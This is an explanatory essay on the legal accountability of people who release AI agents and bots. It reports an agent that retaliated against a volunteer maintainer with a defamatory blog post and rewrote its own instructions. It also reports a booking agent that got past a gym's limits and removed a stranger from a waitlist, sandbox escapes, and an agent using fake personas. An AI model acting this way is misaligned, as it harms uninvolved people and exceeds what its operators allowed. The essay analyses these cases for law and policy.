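# Holding people accountable for the bots they configure and release

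## What does it mean to answer for a bot, and why is it difficult?

A bot is software that acts through an account or interface without a person approving each action. Simple bots follow fixed rules, such as posting the weather every hour or selling a share when its price falls below a set figure. In newer bots, called agents, an AI model chooses the steps toward a goal. A bot's operator is the person or firm that configures and releases it. Accountability for bots concerns when the operator must answer for what the bot does, to whom, and with what consequences. Financial regulators and social media platforms were dealing with these questions long before today's agents existed. Agents make the questions harder because an operator can start one without knowing what it will do, and the people it affects may have no way to learn who the operator is. Both difficulties arose in a well-documented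 case from February 2026.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 AI tools had brought them a surge of poor contributions, and they had adopted a rule that a human who understands the code must stand behind every change. On 10 February one of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, closed a proposal under that rule. It came from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. The account went by the name MJ Rathbun and was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki. OpenClaw, a free agent program released in November 2025, operated the account. Krebs on Security (2026) explained that OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and acts unprompted.

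The proposal swapped one array function for a faster one in three places, which by the agent's measurement cut the running time by 36 percent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", and he thought the code was clearly AI-generated. The agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists its response to the rejection under the heading "Counterattack". It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar speed improvements, published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, and linked to it beneath the closed proposal. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post drew on personal information from the wider internet, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

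The agent published an apology a day after the rejection, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), and went on submitting code to other projects. The Register found that someone had taken down the attack post but could not establish who, while Shambaugh later wrote as though it had stayed up after the apology. About a quarter of the readers who commented took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

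Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation in a follow-up post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. Their messages to the agent were only a few words long, such as "respond how you want" or, when it reported a maintainer's comment, "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent told them about the angry reaction to its post, the operator replied that it should act more professionally. They never explained why they left it running for six more days. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account went quiet.

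Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing or approving it, 20 percent that the operator directed it or watched it happen and consented, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence for autonomy was activity data he assembled from GitHub, which showed the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too fast for a person working by hand. The operator's statement, with its spelling mistakes and wandering argument, read nothing like the agent's prose.

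There were also reasons to doubt that the agent had acted alone. The operator's account cannot be verified, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but added that anyone could easily prompt one to do it. Before the operator's statement, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* had concluded that public information could not settle the question. Supposedly autonomous behaviour had also been traced to humans before. Li (2026) studied 91,792 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and attributed its most famous episodes, in which agents seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity, overwhelmingly to human prompting. Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at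 set intervals, so an agent left alone posts in an even rhythm that human prompting disturbs. Shambaugh's data show a similar regularity, which is strong evidence against a person having typed everything, but much weaker evidence against a person having sent one short message telling the agent to retaliate.

### What the operator chose, and what came from elsewhere

An operator's choices make up the bot's configuration. For MJ Rathbun, on the operator's own account, they were these:

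| Part of the configuration | The operator's choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Several models from several providers, in rotation |
| Instructions | A brief to find and fix bugs in scientific software, plus a personality file called SOUL.md |
| Tools | GitHub's command-line program and a blog |
| Permissions | Accounts of the agent's own, freedom to post without approval, freedom to edit its own instructions |
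| Schedule | Recurring reminders, which the agent created and managed itself |
| Supervision | Replies of five to ten words, and no review before publication |

Two of these choices show that the operator had thought about the risks to themselves. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The rotation among providers meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Nothing comparable protected the strangers whose projects the agent would enter.

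The personality file, written in plain English, describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to hold strong opinions and push back against anyone who tries to intimidate it. Its "only real rule" is that the agent should not be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains no jailbreaking, the elaborate trickery people use to get a model past its safety training, and no instructions to research critics or write about named people. The model generated that plan, along with the rhetoric of prejudice and the made-up details.

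*No Agent's Land*, a study of agents on Moltbook, describes how OpenClaw agents take their beliefs, posting rules and continuity between sessions from a few text files, chiefly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. It treats these files as human-written and concludes that the agents are not fully autonomous. That is only partly right for MJ Rathbun, because OpenClaw's default personality file invites the agent to rewrite it. The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file, or which model added them. Early on, the operator had connected the agent to Moltbook, where it read what other agents wrote. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail, finds that combining language, tools, memory and delegated authority creates new kinds of failure, even when the underlying model performs well on isolated tasks.

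Shambaugh therefore split his 75 percent into two variants, without dividing the odds between them. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and the attack followed predictably from it. In the other, the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits. Misspellings ("Your a scientific programming God!") suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a model's prose, and Shambaugh guesses that the file is a mixture. If the agent wrote the decisive lines, the operator may never have seen the instructions that produced the harm. Yet permission to edit the file was itself a setting. The file also required the agent to report any change to its user, and an operator who kept dated copies could have said what had changed and when.

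In a GitHub comment, the agent defended its operator by arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against reading much into it. The argument is also factually wrong, because this operator could have required approval before each post, withdrawn the agent's access to the blog, or switched off the machine. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) objected to any talk of machine autonomy, arguing that humans build and manage these systems and that safety researchers have an incentive to find danger in them. Even if much of that objection is right, the practical problem remains, because several people built and managed the parts.

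### Who is in the chain

Besides the operator, four other parties recur in disputes over bots. The developer made the underlying model or the agent software. The platform is the service on which the bot holds an account and acts, and the host supplies the computer it runs on or the web space it publishes from. The victim is whoever the bot harms. One party can fill two roles, as GitHub did when it was both the platform where the agent submitted code and the host of its blog. Outsiders could establish little about who filled these roles in the Shambaugh case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Shambaugh among those harmed and OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers, but otherwise lists only an "unknown deployer" and an "unknown large language model".

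The gap matters because no one else in the chain could stop the agent everywhere. Shambaugh pointed out that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they use a mix of commercial and freely downloadable models and run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. GitHub could close an account, and a model provider could refuse a customer, but in this case the customer had other providers to turn to.

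### What accountability requires

Holding someone accountable for a bot requires a known person, a standard that person breached, and a sanction that reaches them. All three were present in one part of the Rathbun affair, though it concerned a news article rather than the bot. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story in an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written and that its reporter had taken from an AI tool. Everyone knew who the publisher was and that journalists must not fabricate quotes. Readers left more than 1,300 comments on the site's statement, the reporter apologised, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh described this as the feedback that keeps people honest, and said it was missing for the agent.

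In the agent's case, the person responsible was unknown from the start. GitHub told The Register that it permits "machine accounts" if the holder supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. That rule already made the operator responsible, but The Register wrote to the address linked to the bot's account and had received no reply by publication. The sanction of losing the account failed for the same reason, since it does little to deter someone who can open another. In the end, the agent stopped after its victim asked.

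Shambaugh called it impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent runs on. He later reported clues to the operator's location and demographic, which suggests that it may not always be impossible, but he withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. His caution points to a problem with exposure as a remedy, since a crowd that learns a name can punish the person heavily without first settling what they did wrong or how much punishment it deserves.

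What the operator did wrong, in law, remains untested. Three kinds of liability could supply the standard:

- Negligence makes a person liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability makes a person liable for harm whether or not they took reasonable care.
- Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another commits on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee.

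Courts will have to decide how far each standard of liability applies to an agent's operator, but the choice of standard determines how much Shambaugh's odds matter. He argues that the precise degree of autonomy makes no difference to the people harmed, which seems right about the harm itself, but it makes a large difference to the operator's fault. An operator who ordered the attack intended it. One who wrote a belligerent file and then didn't monitor the agent was arguably careless. One whose agent became belligerent through its own edits has a better excuse, though not obviously a good one. Strict liability would largely remove these distinctions, and with them the need to reconstruct what happened inside a machine that only the operator can inspect.

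A later case shows how much changes once the operator is identified. In August 2026 Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, exposed an agent that had used fake personas to defend malicious code in an open-source project. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) linked the agent to a British government lab. The agent's conduct was arguably worse than MJ Rathbun's, but this time people could question an institution that had the means to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

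### The licence plate comparison

Registrant liability is a rule that the person on record for a bot, the registrant, answers for what it does. A platform, a broker, a public registry or some other authority might keep the record. The system would work like vehicle licence plates. Any witness to a collision can note the number, but only the authorities can readily match it to a name and address. Similarly, a victim would see a code attached to the bot's actions, and a court or regulator could trace it to the registrant. This would address the worry about witch hunts, since the code wouldn't readily reveal the person's identity to the public.

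The comparison is flawed in several ways. A plate belongs to one heavy object that can be in only one place at a time, whereas an agent, as Shambaugh put it, is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". A missing plate is also easy to notice, while a bot without an identifier looks like any other account and may pass for a human.

The registrant of an agent also has a different role from the registered keeper of a car. A car has a driver, and the keeper is often just the first person the police ask. When an agent acts, there may be no human directing it. The inquiry then ends with the registrant, who must answer for decisions that no human made at the time. The earlier choices of instructions, permissions and supervision therefore matter more, as does whether the registrant made them.

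Police can enforce car registration because cars have to use the roads. An agent can run on a home computer in any country, so a registration rule for bots needs a gatekeeper, an intermediary that bots must go through and that turns away unregistered ones. In February 2026, few gatekeepers did this. Setting up OpenClaw on one's own machine required no registration, and Shambaugh noted that joining Moltbook took only an unverified X account.

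## When does the law already hold an operator liable?

Once a court knows who released a bot, it can apply plenty of existing law. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out, so a lawsuit or criminal charge has to name a human or a company. Depending on the legal route, the claimant or prosecutor may then have to prove carelessness, a relationship between two people, an unusual danger, an agreement or a guilty mind. Courts have hardly begun to apply these tests to agents, but a minor incident in Australia in August 2026 raises nearly all of them.

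A man whom ABC News called Andrew was using OpenClaw, the program that also ran MJ Rathbun, to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way past the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. According to the ABC's account, quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew was then fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It tried removing the person in first place, which the booking software allowed, and told Andrew he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, and it said it couldn't.

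The main evidence for the story is Andrew's own account and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers didn't believe him. But Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency issued a statement about the incident the day after the ABC's report (ASD, 2026). If the story is true, the stranger, the gym and the booking software's supplier all have some grievance against Andrew.

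### Negligence

A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of damage. These elements are much the same across common law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, drew up with more than 20 lawyers.

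An operator would usually be careless in configuring the bot, by giving it wider permissions than the task needs, requiring no approval before actions that affect other people, or leaving it unmonitored. The lawyers in Singapore generally agreed that someone who sets up too few of the safeguards within their control falls short of the standard, and that giving an agent an unsuitable task can also fall short. They could not say how many safeguards are enough. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review their actions where other people's services are involved. A claimant could cite that advice as evidence of what reasonable care involves. ASD issued it after Andrew's bookings, but based it on guidance it had already published.

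The choice of model might also matter. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do this. An operator who picked a model because it refuses less would look careless. Picking a leading model, as Andrew reportedly did, makes a charge of carelessness easier to answer.

An agent's autonomy complicates foreseeability more than the other requirements for liability, because the agent may cause harm in a way that its operator never imagined. The operator can still be liable, since courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that Post Office workers had left unattended, and an explosion burned him. The Post Office was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion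 was not. IMDA's paper applies the same reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its operator may not have expected theft, but should have expected that a trading agent could cause financial loss.

Andrew would have some difficulty avoiding liability under this test. He could not have known about the flaw in the booking software, but moving up a waitlist without waiting pushes someone else down, so harm to a stranger was close to being part of the request.

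Some of the lawyers in Singapore went further and argued that, since everyone now knows that agents behave unpredictably, anyone who releases one has foreseen the unpredictability. Taken literally, this would make operators liable for nearly everything and largely remove the requirement of fault. A more moderate version of the argument seems right, namely that each widely reported incident makes it harder for later operators to argue that they could not have foreseen a similar one. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) makes a similar point about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. It suggests that a court might excuse OpenAI for not foreseeing the first such escape but would be less forgiving of the next.

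Proving what went wrong is a separate problem, because Andrew's instructions, the model, OpenClaw and the booking software all contributed to the result. Some of IMDA's group thought a claimant could find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside an agent. Others replied that courts have long dealt with obscure causes. The law professor Anat Lior said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a court can infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Under English law, where several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm, a claimant may also sometimes succeed by showing that the defendant's breach "materially contributed to the damage", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

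Mishcon de Reya was summarising *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is an industry-led body. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement for publication in July 2026. Courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence could not cover harm by AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it thinks a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly won't be liable for uses it could not foresee. The operator is therefore often more exposed to a negligence claim than the developer.

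A negligence claim in the gym case would probably fail because nobody suffered an injury or damage to property. The stranger lost a place in a queue, and common law courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, let alone for inconvenience. The software supplier might claim the cost of investigating, but that is also a financial loss, and a court could reduce any award because the supplier had left out a basic check.

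Defamation, the route closest to what MJ Rathbun did, has its own test. The taskforce's statement suggests that a person counts as the publisher of an AI's words if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. That is more likely if they reviewed the text beforehand or deployed the AI to publish in the course of a business. Awkwardly, an amateur who never reads what their agent posts is then less likely to count as the publisher than a careful operator who reads everything. The careless operator might still have authorised publication by giving the agent a blog and telling it not to ask. Courts would have to decide how specific the authorisation must be.

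### The defence that the machine acted alone

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligence after its chatbot misinformed a customer. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was obviously responsible for all the information on its website.

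The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The facts were also relatively simple, since the chatbot answered questions on the airline's own website and a customer had good reason to take its answers as the airline's. Liability is harder to determine when an agent acts on other people's systems and does something its operator never wanted.

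California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a civil action by claiming "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The words "or used" cover operators, and the section makes no exception for hobbyists.

The law is narrower than it first appears. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Technology companies and the state's chamber of commerce feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how the AI had behaved. In response to that concern, the enacted text still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability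 and other people's share of the blame (comparative fault).

If Andrew lived in California, he could not defend himself in court by arguing that the agent, not he, had removed the stranger. He could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to find and use a security flaw, and that the supplier was mostly to blame for leaving the flaw there. Judges will have to distinguish "it acted by itself" from "I could not have foreseen what it would do", even though both arguments will often rest on the same evidence.

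### Vicarious liability and agency law

A company is vicariously liable for a delivery driver who hits a pedestrian if the claimant proves that the driver committed a wrong, that the driver was the company's employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was sufficiently connected with the work. The company must then pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. If the same rule covered AI agents, claimants would not have to examine how the operator configured the agent.

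Under English law, according to the taskforce, an operator can't be vicariously liable for what an agent does, because only a legal person can commit a legal wrong and an agent isn't one. A company is still vicariously liable for a human employee who uses an agent carelessly at work. Some organisations also owe duties that they can't pass on to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The taskforce thinks these organisations would probably be liable if an AI caused the harm, even if they weren't negligent themselves. Andrew was acting for himself and owed nobody such a duty.

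Under agency law, one person, the agent, can act for another, the principal. The principal is legally responsible for what the agent does within the authority the principal gave it, or appeared to give it. In an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label rather than a legal one, because software cannot consent to act for anyone or owe them loyalty, and British, Australian and American law require a true agent to do both.

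Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the humans or companies in the principal's position. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which reports their view, considers the principle beyond serious dispute. That is too strong if it means that operators are liable for every harm, because a court can treat an agent's act as its operator's act and still require proof that the operator was careless.

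Applying these doctrines by analogy would also bring in their limits. Employers generally don't pay for harm done by an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own", and principals are not bound by acts outside an agent's authority. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a guide to Australian law, explains these limits, notes that AI agents are neither employees nor legal agents, and advises organisations to assume that they will be liable anyway. The guide reports no known Australian case on the subject. By analogy, Andrew's agent was not on a frolic, because it used improper means to do the job he had given it, and employers often have to pay when an employee does that. An agent that is supposed to fix software but attacks a volunteer's character has strayed much further from its task.

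Deviation of this kind might be more useful as a factor than as a cut-off. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that uses factors already found in tort law, including the operator's control, what the operator authorised and how far the agent departed from its task. The framework does not require treating the software as an employee.

### Strict liability for animals and dangerous things

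Under the traditional common law, someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for any harm it does, however strong the cage. If the claimant can't prove that the species is dangerous, as with a dog, strict liability requires proof that the keeper knew from the animal's past behaviour that it was dangerous.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard want to adapt this way of thinking to AI. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a high-risk system under human control is a pit bull. Freely copied models that pose little risk and have no particular owner are foxes. Dangerous systems with no identifiable owner are wolves,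 which medieval England set out to eliminate.

Andrew's agent had an owner, but it is hard to classify by breed, since the same program can be harmless or dangerous depending on the model and permissions behind it. The older question of what the keeper knew fits better. Andrew had no particular reason for suspicion before the first booking. By the time he asked about the waitlist, the agent had told him that it could book beyond the gym's limits, and he gave it another similar task. He then resembled the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. A court or legislature would still have to adopt this analogy.

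The other candidate is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not known that the shafts connected to the mine. The rule covers a person who brings onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes". UK Human Rights Blog observes that an escaped AI agent fits those words remarkably well. But later courts have confined the rule to isolated escapes from land and have required that the type of harm be foreseeable. The blog expects English judges to keep those limits, because negligence can deal with most of the incidents reported so far. IMDA's group disagreed about whether an agent is a "dangerous thing".

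American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and must not be in common use. A gym-booking agent doesn't carry that risk, and agents in general are quickly coming into common use. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard the technology as socially useful. It would be odd to treat people who use it at home more harshly than its makers.

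### How EU law treats private operators

The EU's AI Act mostly does not cover private individuals who set up an agent at home. It imposes duties on "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, but not on anyone using one in a personal, non-professional activity. A gym member who uses an agent to book classes is clearly excluded. Someone who releases an agent to post in public for fun probably is too, although a court might doubt that conduct aimed at strangers is "purely personal". Data protection law has a similar exemption for private activity, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it did not cover publishing other people's details on an open website. Even where the AI Act applies, it is enforced mainly through regulators and fines, so a victim would usually have to seek compensation under other laws.

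The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products, now including software, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Because this is hard to prove for software, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses or the product obviously malfunctioned.

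The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the commercial supply chain, such as importers. A hobbyist who configures an agent for private use has not put a product on the market, and the directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The directive may cover a commercial developer whose model drives the agent. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they did not use for professional purposes, so they cannot claim for a lost place in a gym class.

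The European Commission also proposed a directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against private operators in Europe therefore depend largely on each country's ordinary law, which can be stricter than the common law. French courts, for example, hold people liable without fault for harm caused by things in their keeping, although it is debatable whether this rule covers software.

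### Contracts made by software

To enforce a contract made by software, a party must show an agreement that the other side intended to be bound by. This is easy when a shop's website accepts an order on terms the shop chose in advance. It is difficult when the software agrees to something no human would have accepted, and the dispute then depends on what the party seeking to enforce the contract knew.

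The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices, so a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract if one side was mistaken and the other knew it.

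Since both sides had acted through programs, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when he wrote it. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised a gross error, and would have ruled for Quoine on that test.

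The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer decided in advance how it would respond. An agent chooses steps that nobody wrote down, so a court that examined its programmer's knowledge would often find nothing relevant. Operators could then keep windfalls on the ground that they hadn't known about them. Mance's test avoids this, but IMDA's paper warns that the test would make commerce less certain, since the outcome would depend on what a judge thought reasonable.

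Andrew's first bookings are a small example of the problem. If the gym wanted to cancel them, it would say its software had accepted them by mistake. Andrew didn't know about any mistake while the agent was making the bookings, but he found out minutes later. A reasonable gym member would have recognised the error at once.

The reverse problem is whether an operator can escape a bargain that their own agent made. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that the answer will depend on how much authority the consumer actually gave the agent, and on whether the way they set it up led others to rely on it. None of this would help the stranger on the waitlist. A contract ordinarily binds and benefits only the people who made it, and the stranger had no contract with Andrew.

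### Crimes that require intent

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In the first major case about software that did more than its author planned, the court had to decide what he needed to have intended. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anyone's work, so he limited how often the program would copy itself onto the same machine. But he set the limit badly, and copies piled up and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

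Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government only had to prove he meant to gain access without authorisation. Congress has since divided the offence into several that differ in the mental state required for the damage, but the ones closest to Morris's conduct still require intentional access.

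Someone who sends out an agent to break into computers is therefore in Morris's position, and cannot escape liability by saying that it did more harm than planned. But there is an intent gap if an agent sent to book a gym class breaks into a computer, because the operator never intended a break-in and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind that could intend one. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' concern that intent under the main US hacking law is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself.

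Australia's federal Criminal Code is similar. A person commits an offence if they intentionally access or change restricted data, knowing that they have no authority to do so. Andrew's first request was innocent. His second looks worse because he had by then learned that the agent could get round the gym's limits. But he only asked whether a move was possible, and he tried to undo it when he heard what had happened. A prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge. If he had told the agent to remove the next two people as well, the case would be straightforward.

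In February 2015, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a programmer in Amsterdam, about a post by his Twitter bot. The bot stitched together random sentences from his old tweets, and in an exchange with another bot it produced what read as a threat to kill people at an event in the city. By his account, the police told him he was responsible because the bot bore his name and used his words. He deleted it at their request and was not prosecuted, so no court tested their theory. That theory would make owning the bot enough for liability, but a threat under Dutch criminal law requires intent.

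Dutch law could narrow the gap, because it counts it as intent if a person knowingly accepts a considerable chance of the result. That could cover an operator who had seen an agent misbehave and let it carry on. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would go further. In their view, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, judges cannot observe intent directly, so they infer it from conduct. Judges also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, and could do the same for AI. The comparison with companies is of limited help, however, because courts usually find a company's intent in the mind of a human who works for it, and in Andrew's case no human had the intent. Attributing it to him anyway would mean convicting him of something he neither wanted nor knew about, which is much harder to justify when the penalty may be prison than when it is damages.

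### When no one may be liable

Stanciuc reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being legally answerable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Under existing rules, the outcome he fears could happen if an operator picks a reputable model, limits its permissions and checks on it regularly, and it still causes a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen. The operator was not negligent and had no criminal intent, the developer may not have been negligent either, and strict liability doesn't apply. IMDA accepts in its paper that in such a case there may be no one to hold liable, and that governments would have to choose whether to leave the loss with the victim.

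Others think ordinary negligence law can fill much of the gap. Calo expects it to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticised the common assumption that AI is too disruptive for existing liability rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his conclusion as a call for targeted refinements to tort law. This view seems largely right for physical injury and property damage. Most operators whose agents do serious harm will have skipped some precaution, and fewer harms will count as unforeseeable as incidents accumulate.

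The reply is weaker for the harms that online agents most often cause. If Andrew had knowingly broken into the booking system himself, he could have faced prosecution, however trivial the stranger's loss. Because the agent did it, he can be accused only of carelessness, and negligence law covers far fewer harms than the law on deliberate wrongs. It mostly excludes lost opportunities, wasted time and minor financial losses. An agent's autonomy can therefore leave a victim without a remedy even when the operator was plainly careless.

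Trespass to goods, the wrong of interfering with someone's property, might cover some of these cases. In 2026 an English court held Saudi Arabia liable for it after the kingdom infected a critic's phones with spyware. The kingdom did so deliberately, though, and according to UK Human Rights Blog there is no known case about software that entered someone's database without anyone intending it. Bills before the US Congress would make developers liable, which would close part of the gap but do little about careless operators.

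## Have laws on social media bots changed what operators do?

Negligence law requires damage, and much of what bots do online harms many people too slightly for any of them to sue. Some legislatures have therefore banned certain uses of bots even when no one can prove damage, usually by forbidding bots to pass as human. The California Legislature was the first, with *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect on 1 July 2019. Legislators were worried about the fake accounts that Russian agents had used around the 2016 presidential election, and about businesses that bought followers and reviews.

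### What SB 1001 prohibits

The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed this wording because it excludes people who merely schedule their tweets or set up a holiday auto-reply. The lawyer Richard Schwartz noted in *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (ABTL, 2019) that the law does not define "substantially all". A customer service account where an employee takes over after a few automated questions might not count as a bot.

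An operator breaks the law only if they intend both to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive that person about the content of the message. The deception must also be aimed at a sale or a vote. Schwartz gave the example of a Twitter account that automatically relays highway patrol alerts. Its operator would not break the law even if they tried to pass it off as a human, because they are not trying to sell anything or sway an election.

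Operators are not liable under SB 1001 if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot. Schwartz thought a label in the account's name or profile would probably be enough. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* explains that the label is optional for bots that don't deceive anyone and gives no protection under other laws.

SB 1001 imposes no duties on platforms. An earlier draft gave them 72 hours to decide whether to remove or label any account a user reported, but the legislature dropped this requirement. The law's ban applies to bots on any public-facing website or app. EFF and Schwartz both wrote that the law covers only bots on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but the text does not support that reading. The figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only when it exempts platforms from any duty.

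Three typical bots show how much the law leaves out:

| Requirement | Spam bot posing as a pill seller's happy customers | Political bot posing as local voters | Hobbyist's undisclosed coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated account | Yes | Yes, unless people write the posts | Probably |
| Intent to hide that it is a bot | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Intent to deceive about the content | Yes | Depends on the posts | Usually not |
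| Aimed at a sale or a vote | Sale | Vote, if one is in view | Neither |
| Unlawful under SB 1001 | Yes | Sometimes | No |

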